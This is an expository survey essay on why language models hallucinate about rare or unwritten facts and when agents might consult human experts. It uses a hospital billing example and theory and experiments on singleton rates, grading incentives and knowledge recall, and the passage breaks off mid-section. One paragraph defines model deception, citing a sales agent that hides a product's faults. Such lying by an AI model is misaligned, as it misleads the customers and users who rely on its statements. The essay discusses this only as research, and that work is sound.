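# Hallucination and long-tail knowledge gaps in language models as reasons for consulting human experts

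## The problem, the proposed remedy and the terms

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. They sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. The problem is worst for subjects that the training text rarely or never mentions. Developers now connect these models to software that edits files, queries databases and sends messages, so a falsehood can lead to a wrong action. One proposed remedy is to let the system pause mid-task, ask a human expert a question, and continue with the answer.

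Suppose a hospital asks such a system to update its billing software, and the system runs into three gaps. First, the software reads claim files with an old library (a package of ready-made code), which has an option that decides whether a blank field counts as zero or as missing. The manual covers this option in one paragraph, and hardly anyone has written about it since. Second, one insurer's claims keep coming out a dollar wrong. The billing clerks could explain that years ago they agreed with this insurer by telephone, and never wrote down, that they would round each line of a claim to the nearest dollar before adding up. For all other insurers, they round only the total. Three lines of $10.60 therefore come to $33 for this insurer and $32 for the others. Third, several hundred old invoices turn out to contain mistakes. The system could reissue them, but the manager has not said whether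 to touch old invoices.

Each question has a reasonable-looking guess. Leaving the library option blank probably means zero, insurers probably round totals, and a manager who wants correct bills probably wants the old ones corrected too. Any of these guesses may be wrong, and each has to be checked differently. The library option can be checked in the manual, and the rounding with a clerk. Only the manager can decide whether to correct the old invoices, and even an expert in billing couldn't make that decision for them.

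An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, the software through which it acts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define agents slightly more broadly, as software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe why a false belief spreads further in an agent than in a chat. The agent keeps a picture of its surroundings, plans from it, acts, observes the result, stores the result in memory and revises the picture. So the billing agent assumes that blank means zero, sets the option, sees the program run without errors, records the setting as working, and builds the monthly report on it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, add that an agent usually does this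 silently, so no log shows which assumption filled the gap and nobody gets a chance to object.

### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" widened from text that departs from a source given to the model, such as a summary that contradicts the article, to include fluent output that is wrong about the world. Researchers still disagree about how broad the definition should be. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the broad sense, describing hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for a narrower one, in which output is a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and factual correctness is a separate problem to be measured separately. The broad sense is more useful for a hospital that sends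 out a wrong claim, so here a hallucination means a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. It needs to be distinguished from three related concepts.

First, most errors are not hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucination as one kind of erroneous output, and spelling mistakes as another. If the billing agent writes a loop that skips the last claim in each file, it has made an error without stating anything false about insurers or libraries. Software tests would catch this error, while asking a clerk would be little help.

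Outdated information is harder to separate from hallucination. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023. Asked after the 2024 Paris Games where the latest Summer Olympics were held, it answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong but consistent with the training data, so by their definition it is not a hallucination. They contrast this with a model that describes the book collection of a nonexistent shop in Hong Kong. The wide definition would count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, so it needs an explicit exception for statements that were true when the training data ended. Such statements are outdated, and a current document usually corrects them.

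Deception differs from hallucination in that the model already has the true answer, so consulting a human expert does not remedy it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, say that a model lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the receiver to accept the statement as true. If the belief itself is false, the model is merely inaccurate. A model's "belief" here is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to mislead, provided that its answers to related questions agree. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, make the same distinction between unintentional falsehoods and knowing ones that serve some further goal, as when a sales agent hides a product's faults.

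A model can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says "I don't know". Whether it abstains at the right times depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the example of a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Calibration does not guarantee abstention, because a perfectly calibrated model with a 30% chance of being right about the blank fields could still answer.

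### Rare, unwritten and out of reach

Long-tail knowledge consists of the very many facts that each appear rarely, or not at all, in a model's training data. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, note that the field has no single agreed definition. Their own broad definition includes rare entities, specialist practice, languages and histories with little presence online, events after the end of training, and know-how that people seldom write down. That breadth suits a review, but it is awkward for deciding whom to ask, because it groups the library option with the rounding arrangement although only one of them exists in writing.

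Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often find hard to put into words. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *The tacit dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". The rounding arrangement is only weakly tacit, because a clerk could explain it in one sentence if asked. The same clerk may also recognize claims that the insurer will reject, without being able to explain how, and a typed question from an agent is much less likely to elicit that knowledge.

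How often a fact appears in the training data matters because of how developers build models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text, and post-training then shapes how it answers. Kalai and colleagues base part of their statistical account of hallucination on the singleton rate, the share of facts of a given kind that appear exactly once in the training data. Formally, they count the prompts that appear exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know" and divide by N, the number of training examples.

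A model may get a rare fact wrong because it never stored the fact (an encoding failure) or because it stored the fact but cannot produce it when asked (a recall failure). In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test for the difference without examining the model's internals. They put each question to a model several times and compute g(q), the share of correct answers among those that a grader can mark right or wrong. They count a fact as encoded if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the original context, such as a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the fact. They count it as known only if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on all four of a set of questions without that context, which vary the wording and run in both directions (where did the band Oasis play its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). If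 the billing agent's model did store the manual's paragraph on blank fields, a better prompt or longer reasoning might retrieve it without anyone interrupting a programmer.

### Asking for knowledge, for instructions and for permission

Consultation means that an agent asks a person for knowledge in the middle of a task and then continues the task itself. This last step distinguishes it from learning to defer, an older line of research in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass on. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions, a classifier that predicts and a "rejector" that chooses whether the classifier or the expert should predict. When the rejector picks the expert for a case, the expert's decision stands and the system does no more work on it. The consulting agent must still understand what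 the clerk said about rounding and turn it into working code.

Agents also stop for reasons unrelated to expertise. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates requests for a missing fact ("Which of the two files do you mean?") from requests for approval ("May I permanently delete this file?"), and points out that an agent can need permission even when it has every fact. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly distinguish three gaps. In a specification gap, the instruction leaves out something the next operation requires, as in "give Sarah a bonus" with no amount and two Sarahs on the payroll. The agent should then ask for the missing details. In a verification gap, the agent cannot confirm the state of things, so it should run one limited check and hand over to a person if the check fails. In an authority gap, nobody has approved a step with serious consequences, such as reissuing several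 hundred invoices.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps by where the answer lies. When an airline customer asks for a "later" flight, only the customer can say how much later, but the ticket number is in the reservation system, so the agent should look it up instead of asking. This rule is sound for both items, but it doesn't readily cover the rounding arrangement, a fact about the world that no database returns and that the manager who gave the instruction may never have heard of.

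Much of the writing about when agents should ask assumes they will ask one person, the user, who wrote the instruction and has the authority to approve actions. Feng and colleagues describe a level of autonomy at which the user acts as the agent's consultant, from whom it may seek both expert knowledge and preferences. In the hospital, different people give instructions, approve actions and have expert knowledge. This distinction affects what an experiment can prove. If an agent does better after asking what "later" means, that is evidence about unclear instructions, not about whether an expert's knowledge would have helped.

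### The argument in six premises

Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, a study of agents in the video game Minecraft, come closest to stating the whole case for consultation in one place. Set out in full, it has six premises:

1. Training leaves language models confidently wrong about rare facts.
2. These gaps persist in current models.
3. For some of the gaps, other remedies (search, longer reasoning, another model) fall short.
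4. The agent can tell when it has met such a gap.
5. A person has the missing knowledge, and the agent can use the answer.
6. The gain from asking exceeds the cost.

The conclusion is that agents should, for some gaps, stop and consult a person. This holds only if other remedies fall short, the person has the missing knowledge, and the answer is worth the cost of asking. If the manual explains the library option, the agent has no reason to ask anyone, however badly the model guessed. If the last clerk who remembered the telephone call has retired, asking gains nothing. And an hour of a clerk's time may be worth more than a dollar's difference on a handful of claims.

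Remedies and costs are tangled together, because an agent seldom knows beforehand whether the answer is written down somewhere. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model the choice. In each period an agent can search the records or get on with work that does not depend on the answer, and it can leave a question with a person meanwhile. Every period of delay has a cost, as do each search, each interruption and each answer. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

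q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p and α both at one half, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The chance falls to about 17% after one failure, 10% after two and under 6% after three. Each failure makes it more likely that the rule was never written down, and at some point asking the clerk becomes more efficient than searching again. The model is built on the assumption that people's answers are correct, so it presupposes much of the fifth premise.

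The premise about recognising gaps is necessary only in a weak form. Some rule or signal, called the trigger, has to make the agent stop, but it need not be the model's own uncertainty. The hospital could require agents to check with the billing desk before changing any insurer's calculation. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian favour triggers like this, which depend on the requirements of the operation rather than the model's confidence. But a fixed rule will sometimes force pointless questions and will miss gaps that nobody foresaw. The case for consultation is much stronger if agents can notice gaps themselves.

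That leaves the two premises about training and current models. The case for asking about rare published facts depends on them heavily: a better model might know the library option next year, and the reason to ask would go. The case for unwritten facts hardly depends on them at all. A model with flawless recall of everything ever published would still not know about the telephone call, so the agent needs a clerk whatever the right theory of hallucination turns out to be. (Unwritten is not quite the same as undiscoverable. A patient agent might work out the rounding rule from years of paid claims, which is one more reason to test the premise about other remedies case by case.)

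The first premise does bear on unwritten facts. Hesitation could prompt an agent to ask for help, but if models are confident when they are wrong, the agent is least likely to ask when a clerk could help most. Evidence that training produces confident error therefore strengthens the case for having an expert available, but also gives us less reason to expect that the agent will consult one.

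## Why training produces confident errors about rare facts

Pretraining leads a model to produce falsehoods about facts it has rarely seen, even if every sentence it learns from is true. Post-training could teach the model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but most tests developers use to compare models give more points for a guess than for "I don't know". Much of the theory behind both claims comes from Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech.

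### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) deals with facts that follow no rule, such as a woman having eaten a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Anyone who knows arithmetic can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it anywhere, but nobody can work out what a stranger had for lunch by reasoning. The same is true of birthdays and of many of the details a billing agent needs about particular insurers.

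No training text contains all such facts. To estimate how much it leaves out, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose that ten sentences in a training text each give somebody's birthday. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three come from the obituaries of three different people. Now remove one sentence at random and look for the same birthday among the remaining nine. It will be missing only if the removed sentence came from an obituary, which happens 30% of the time. The Good–Turing estimate treats the next, unread sentence in the same way. The chance that it gives a birthday not yet in the text is about 30%, which is the number of birthdays that appear exactly once divided by the number of sentences. (Three of the five people appear once, but the estimate divides by sentences, not people.)

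If about 30% of future birthday sentences will concern people a model has not read about, a model that predicts text well should assign about 30% of its probability to such sentences. This does no harm when the model only predicts, as when a phone suggests the next word. But when the same model generates text, about 30% of its birthday sentences will concern these people, and it doesn't know which date belongs to which person. With 365 dates to choose from, almost all of these birthdays will be false.

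The model could avoid these errors by repeating Einstein's birthday forever. It would then greatly overstate how common that sentence is, so it would be badly calibrated. Calibration here concerns generated facts: among the facts that a calibrated model generates with a given probability, that probability is also, on average, how often they occur in real text. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99% over the possible training texts,

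hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. They assume that each document contains at most one such fact, that all the training facts are true, and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another.

The last two terms are corrections. The final one, 7/√n, drops below one percentage point at about half a million documents. The other is negligible for lunches, because the false combinations of person, dish, place and day vastly outnumber the true ones. For birthdays, with 364 false dates for every true one, it is 0.82, so the formula gives almost no information. The later theorem described below largely removes this weakness.

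Kalai and Vempala show that the theory cannot guarantee a hallucination rate much higher than this floor. They describe an artificial model that repeats known facts most of the time and invents unseen ones at exactly the Good–Turing rate. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once.

Even a text as large as the web can mention some facts only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that minutes of public meetings are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats, and that developers remove duplicates from training data. In many collections, the share of items that occur once also stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

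The assumption about unseen statements is the easiest to question. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and will hallucinate less. An insurer's rounding rule is also partly predictable. Most insurers round the total, so a model that guesses this will usually be right, but it will be wrong about the exceptions.

### Recognising a true statement and producing one

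The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues covers all kinds of errors and allows for questions and "I don't know" as a valid answer. Its main idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so whatever makes recognition difficult also causes errors in generated text.

To make this precise, they turn the model into a contestant in a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half the test items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text. The other half are plausible falsehoods, all equally likely. The model does not answer in words. Instead, its probabilities count as its answers: if it would generate a statement with a probability above a certain threshold, it has classified the statement as valid, and otherwise as an error. Kalai and colleagues then prove, for any pretrained model, that

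err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misclassifies.
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The threshold in the test is 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements from above the threshold and how often the training text contains those same statements.

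The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test and share that half equally, so each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model gives a false statement a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, it generates that statement more than twice as often as the test includes it. Rating true statements too low also leads to false output. A calibrated model gives the low-rated statements, taken together, as much probability as the training text does. The true ones can absorb very little of it, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to falsehoods.

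For a person whose birthday the training text never mentions, one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. It is right about all the false items and wrong about all the true ones, which makes err_iiv one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, almost identical to the model's actual error rate of 364/365. The bound is not useful for the library's blank-field option, which has only one wrong answer. In that case |V|/|E| is 1 and cancels the first term, although a model that guesses blindly would still be wrong half the time.

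This argument holds only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises a penalty that grows when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs. If the model generated its high-rated statements too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor could reduce the penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the penalty as this factor changes, so it should be near zero once training has settled. They also reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

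For facts without a pattern, the classification result leads back to the singleton rate, sr. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with birthdays: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The exact floor is slightly lower. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms together come to about one percentage point, so a calibrated model would be wrong at least 19% of the time. That assumes users ask about the same people as the training text does. If they ask about more obscure people, the error rate should be higher.

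In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. DeepSeek-V3 had already been through post-training, so the pretraining theorem cannot by itself explain why it didn't abstain.

Some errors have causes other than rarity. The same model miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in ten out of ten trials, because language models process text in chunks of several letters. A related model that reasons at length spelled the word out and counted correctly. The singleton account also poorly explains invented references to books and articles, since authors and libraries mention most publications many times. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models have too little capacity to store them all. A database lookup or a better model may fix such errors, so they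 are weak evidence for consulting a person.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training has not taught models to say that they don't know, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so abstaining is never the best strategy, whatever the model believes. A model that is 60% confident in an answer can expect 0.6 points from guessing and none from abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of earning a point.

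Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses L points. A guess made with confidence p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A grader who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake.) At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 90%, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer.

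| Confidence in the best guess | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

*Expected score for guessing. Abstaining scores 0 in every column.*

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests grade answers only as right or wrong. SWE-bench, one of the nine, checks whether a model's software patch passes a set of automated tests, so an agent that stopped to ask which setting to use would get no credit for asking. The choice of score can also determine which model looks better. Kalai and colleagues report that on short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the later gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% against 22%) but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

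An agent that can search the web has the same incentive to guess when its search finds nothing conclusive. Adding a few specialised hallucination tests wouldn't change much, because developers would still choose models by their scores on the main tests. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main tests to state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, as some school exams do.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how the choice of grading affects the apparent value of a simple remedy for hallucination. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The remedy was to have each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. This reduced errors for all four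 models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

The result changed when the instructions stated how abstentions and errors would count. With the equivalent of a one-point penalty, the remedy raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other two also improved. With no penalty, the instructions told the models always to guess, and each improved slightly by picking the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. But without the remedy, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, so they would have done better by never answering, even though the instructions had stated the penalty.

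This is good evidence that the usual grading works against a useful remedy, but weaker evidence that grading caused the overconfidence, because the experiment did not train any model under either scheme. Models also scored poorly at high penalties, which suggests that announcing the stakes isn't enough and that models would have to learn to respond to them. In ordinary use, somebody also has to set the stakes, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift, and users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

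### Experiments with controlled training data

Commercial developers seldom reveal their training data, so outsiders cannot count how often a fact appears in it. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, avoided this problem by building their own training sets. In their first experiment, each statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, all taken from the film database IMDb. They varied how often statements were likely to repeat and drew 10,000 of them for each training set. They then trained very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before, and so can easily attach the wrong director to a film.

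As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The increase fits the theory. Its slope is half what one would expect from a perfectly calibrated model, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of facts seen once. Miao and Kearns therefore use the formula to describe how the three quantities change together, not to predict exact rates.

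Their second experiment used two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, which are real language models but small and old, all with fewer than a billion parameters. They wrote 10,000 synthetic biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer, and sampled training sets in which between 15.5% and 99.8% of the facts appeared only once. Models trained on sets with fewer of these one-time facts hallucinated less and learned faster.

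Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models overconfident. In a training set where about 28% of the facts appeared once, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. The smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy when prompted for particular facts stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the change. They think the model came to favour the repeated facts and produced uncertain ones less often. This is a mild version of reciting Einstein's birthday and has a similar drawback, since a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

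The timing of the repetition mattered a great deal. Late repetition helped both T5 models but made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. The GPT-2 models improved only with early repetition, and then by just 8–10%. Most current chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what the technique would do for them. The experiments do support the more general claim that facts seen once drive hallucination, at least when a small model learns structured facts. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for publication.)

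### Whether models must hallucinate, and how often

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to stop a model from hallucinating. The 2024 theorem had raised the hope that it would be, because it made calibration appear to be the cause. Das and Srivastava separate whether a model must hallucinate from how often it does, and answer both questions with a simpler quantity than calibration, the "innovation rate", which is the probability that the model generates a statement that was not in its training data.

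In this framework every training statement is true, so a model that only repeats its training data never hallucinates. Das and Srivastava prove that the converse almost holds. If at most K statements are true and |U| statements are missing from the training data, then any one unseen statement has at most a K/|U| chance of being true, because nothing in the data distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. So if a model has any chance of generating an unseen statement, then with probability at least 1 − K/|U| it has some chance of hallucinating.

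The question of how often has a similar answer. For any chance of failure c between K/|U| and 1, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − c:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(c|U|)).

If at most one unseen statement in 10,000 is true, and c is 1%, the expression in brackets is 99%. A model that produces new statements in 10% of its output then hallucinates in at least 9.9% of its output, whether or not it is calibrated. The size of the training data does not appear directly in the formula. Under the same assumptions, the older bound became uninformative as the data grew, so enough text might still have solved the problem. The new result rules this out for any model that keeps producing new statements.

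In a small experiment, Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, then had people and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. However, this is weak evidence about factual errors, since a text can pass for a review and still be false.

The framework also uses an unusual definition of truth, under which a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. By that standard, a correct statement of the insurer's rounding arrangement would be a hallucination, because nobody wrote the arrangement down. The theorems therefore apply most directly to facts like the library option that appear in writing, but rarely. Only the underlying reasoning carries over to unwritten facts, which is that a model cannot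 identify the true rule if nothing in its training data distinguishes it from the false ones. The framework also leaves out new statements that follow from rules, such as a correct sum that nobody has written down. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get those wrong.

These results do not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and Vempala say so, and Kalai and colleagues limit the claim of inevitability to base models, which have only been through pretraining. They describe a system that would never hallucinate: it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". The bound does not constrain this system because it is very badly calibrated as a predictor of text. The system is also consistent with Das and Srivastava's result, since "I don't know" is not really a new statement. The theorems also do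 not predict many errors on common facts. Country capitals, for example, appear often in the training data, their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

Abstaining well does not necessarily require a more capable model. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with a little knowledge of it must estimate how reliable its answer is.

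The system with the database and the calculator could not do the hospital's work, though, because a billing agent has to write new code. Most of that code follows rules that a model can learn, but some of it depends on arbitrary facts, and the bounds apply to those facts. If the agent abstains when it needs one, it avoids making a false claim about the insurer, but the bills still don't go out. Abstaining prevents hallucination but leaves the agent without the knowledge it needs, and consulting a human expert is one way to get it.

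### Learning from someone who can spot errors

Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements. An older algorithm shows how this could work. In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kalai and colleagues (2018) imagine a model that learns from poems by four-year-olds and articles from a leading mathematics journal. The model may learn to imitate the style of the articles but fail to detect that its own proofs are invalid, because it has seen only valid ones. They therefore give it access to an "oracle", which reports whether any given example is invalid. The oracle might be a person, or a program such as a compiler that rejects badly formed code.

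The algorithm works as follows:

1. Collect true examples and start an empty list of known errors.
2. Find the model that best fits the true examples while giving zero probability to everything on the list.
3. Generate a batch of outputs from this model and ask the oracle about each.
4. If none is invalid, stop and keep the model. Otherwise add the invalid ones to the list and return to step 2.
5. If a fixed number of rounds passes without success, pick one of the earlier models at random. Let it produce only outputs that at least one later model could also produce, and have it give a known valid output in all other cases.

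The last step matters because the algorithm might otherwise search for a very long time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if the final model must belong to the family of models under consideration, the number of questions to the oracle can grow exponentially with the complexity of the problem. If the algorithm may combine models, as it does in step 5, the number grows only in proportion to

M² · log|Q| / (ε₁² · ε₂).

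Here M is the largest possible penalty for a poor fit, |Q| is the number of candidate models, ε₁ is how far the result may fall short of the best valid fit, and ε₂ is the acceptable share of invalid outputs. Halving ε₂ doubles the number of questions.

Theorists regard this as efficient, but it would be unworkable if people had to serve as the oracle for a modern model. For a model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, log|Q| alone is about 11 billion. The guarantee covers the worst case, and a real system might need far fewer judgments, but the proof doesn't show how many fewer. The algorithm also assumes that step 2 is practical, which is a demanding assumption for large neural networks.

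A more recent theoretical paper supports the idea that examples of errors carry information that true examples lack. According to *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a detector typically cannot learn to recognise hallucinations from correct statements alone, but it can if it also sees incorrect statements labelled as such. It is still an open question how many labels the detector needs and whether it works if some of them are wrong.

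These results support human feedback during training, which is different from consultation during a task. The oracle in the 2018 algorithm rejects outputs but never supplies the right answer. If the billing agent's model rounded the total for the insurer with the special arrangement, the oracle would reject that output. The model would learn not to repeat it, but it wouldn't learn that this insurer rounds each line. The clerks know this, but the algorithm has no step for consulting them.

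## Rare facts that are missing and rare facts that are stored but not recalled

The singleton rate concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training data, but models also do badly on facts that appear ten or a hundred times. Longer reasoning may help when a model has stored such a fact but fails to recall it, but not when it never stored the fact. For years, researchers mostly attributed errors on rare facts to missing knowledge. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the strongest models have stored most of the rare facts in Wikipedia and often fail to recall them.

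### Counting the documents behind a question

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues studied how much relevant text a model needs to answer quiz questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They searched five large collections of training text with software that recognises people, places and things. For the Dante question, they counted any document that mentioned both Dante and Florence as relevant.

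This measure is rough, since a document can mention both without giving Dante's birthplace. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. The count still predicted which questions a model would get right. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

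People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the idea that questions about rare facts are simply harder is a poor explanation for the models' results.

Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the documents themselves caused the difference in accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web pages. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document (about 30% of the collection) and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did significantly worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few, so the deletion had little effect there. The second model had also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, which may account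 for some of the drop.

On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human performance, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 as an example of the size needed for "competitive" accuracy. Both figures are long extrapolations, because the largest BLOOM model was only about 300 times the size of the smallest.

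Collecting more text looked no more promising. Mostly the same facts were rare in all five collections, and five times as much data usually brought small gains. Giving models the right Wikipedia paragraph along with the question helped far more. With that paragraph, they did best on the rarest facts, as people had.

### How later models changed the picture

Newer models know many facts that earlier ones lacked. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes asking each new model about Hackergame, a hacking contest run by students at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew of the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenge titles from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from multiple years.

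Larger models still answer more questions about obscure facts correctly. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and used them to test 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning ability improved much faster, and small models matched the reasoning scores of older, far larger ones.

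Li explains the contrast in terms of information. A model can learn a rule once and apply it everywhere, but it has to store each arbitrary fact separately. If a university could have been founded in any of about 500 years, the exact year takes about nine bits to store, since 2^9 is 512. Estimates of a model's capacity range from two to four bits per parameter, so the year takes up the equivalent of two to five parameters, and better reasoning doesn't reduce that.

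On the whole test, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. On the rarest tier, the strongest models scored only 22–28%. A typical question in that tier asks for the research area of a little-cited computer scientist, plus one genuine paper, system, institution or co-author. The scores are low partly because Li used Gemini 3.1 Pro to set the tier's boundary, and the tier contains questions that Gemini failed. Li's scoring also treats "I don't know" as no better than a wrong answer, so a cautious model can appear to know less than it does.

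Scores like these can't show whether a model lacks a fact or merely fails to recall it. The estimate of 10^18 parameters has the same weakness because it extrapolates a trend in correct answers, and a model may have stored facts that it fails to recall.

### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion, studied this distinction. They took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and wrote ten questions about each. Two test whether a model has encoded the fact, four test knowledge of it, and four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions. Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times with "thinking" (text that a model generates before its answer) and eight times without. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the resulting answers, about 4.5 million in total. GPT-5's grades matched Gemini's on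 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers.

A model needs to pass only one of the encoding tasks, which supply the source passage. It must pass all four knowledge questions (two forward, two in reverse), which omit the passage. The encoding tasks never allow thinking, because the model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

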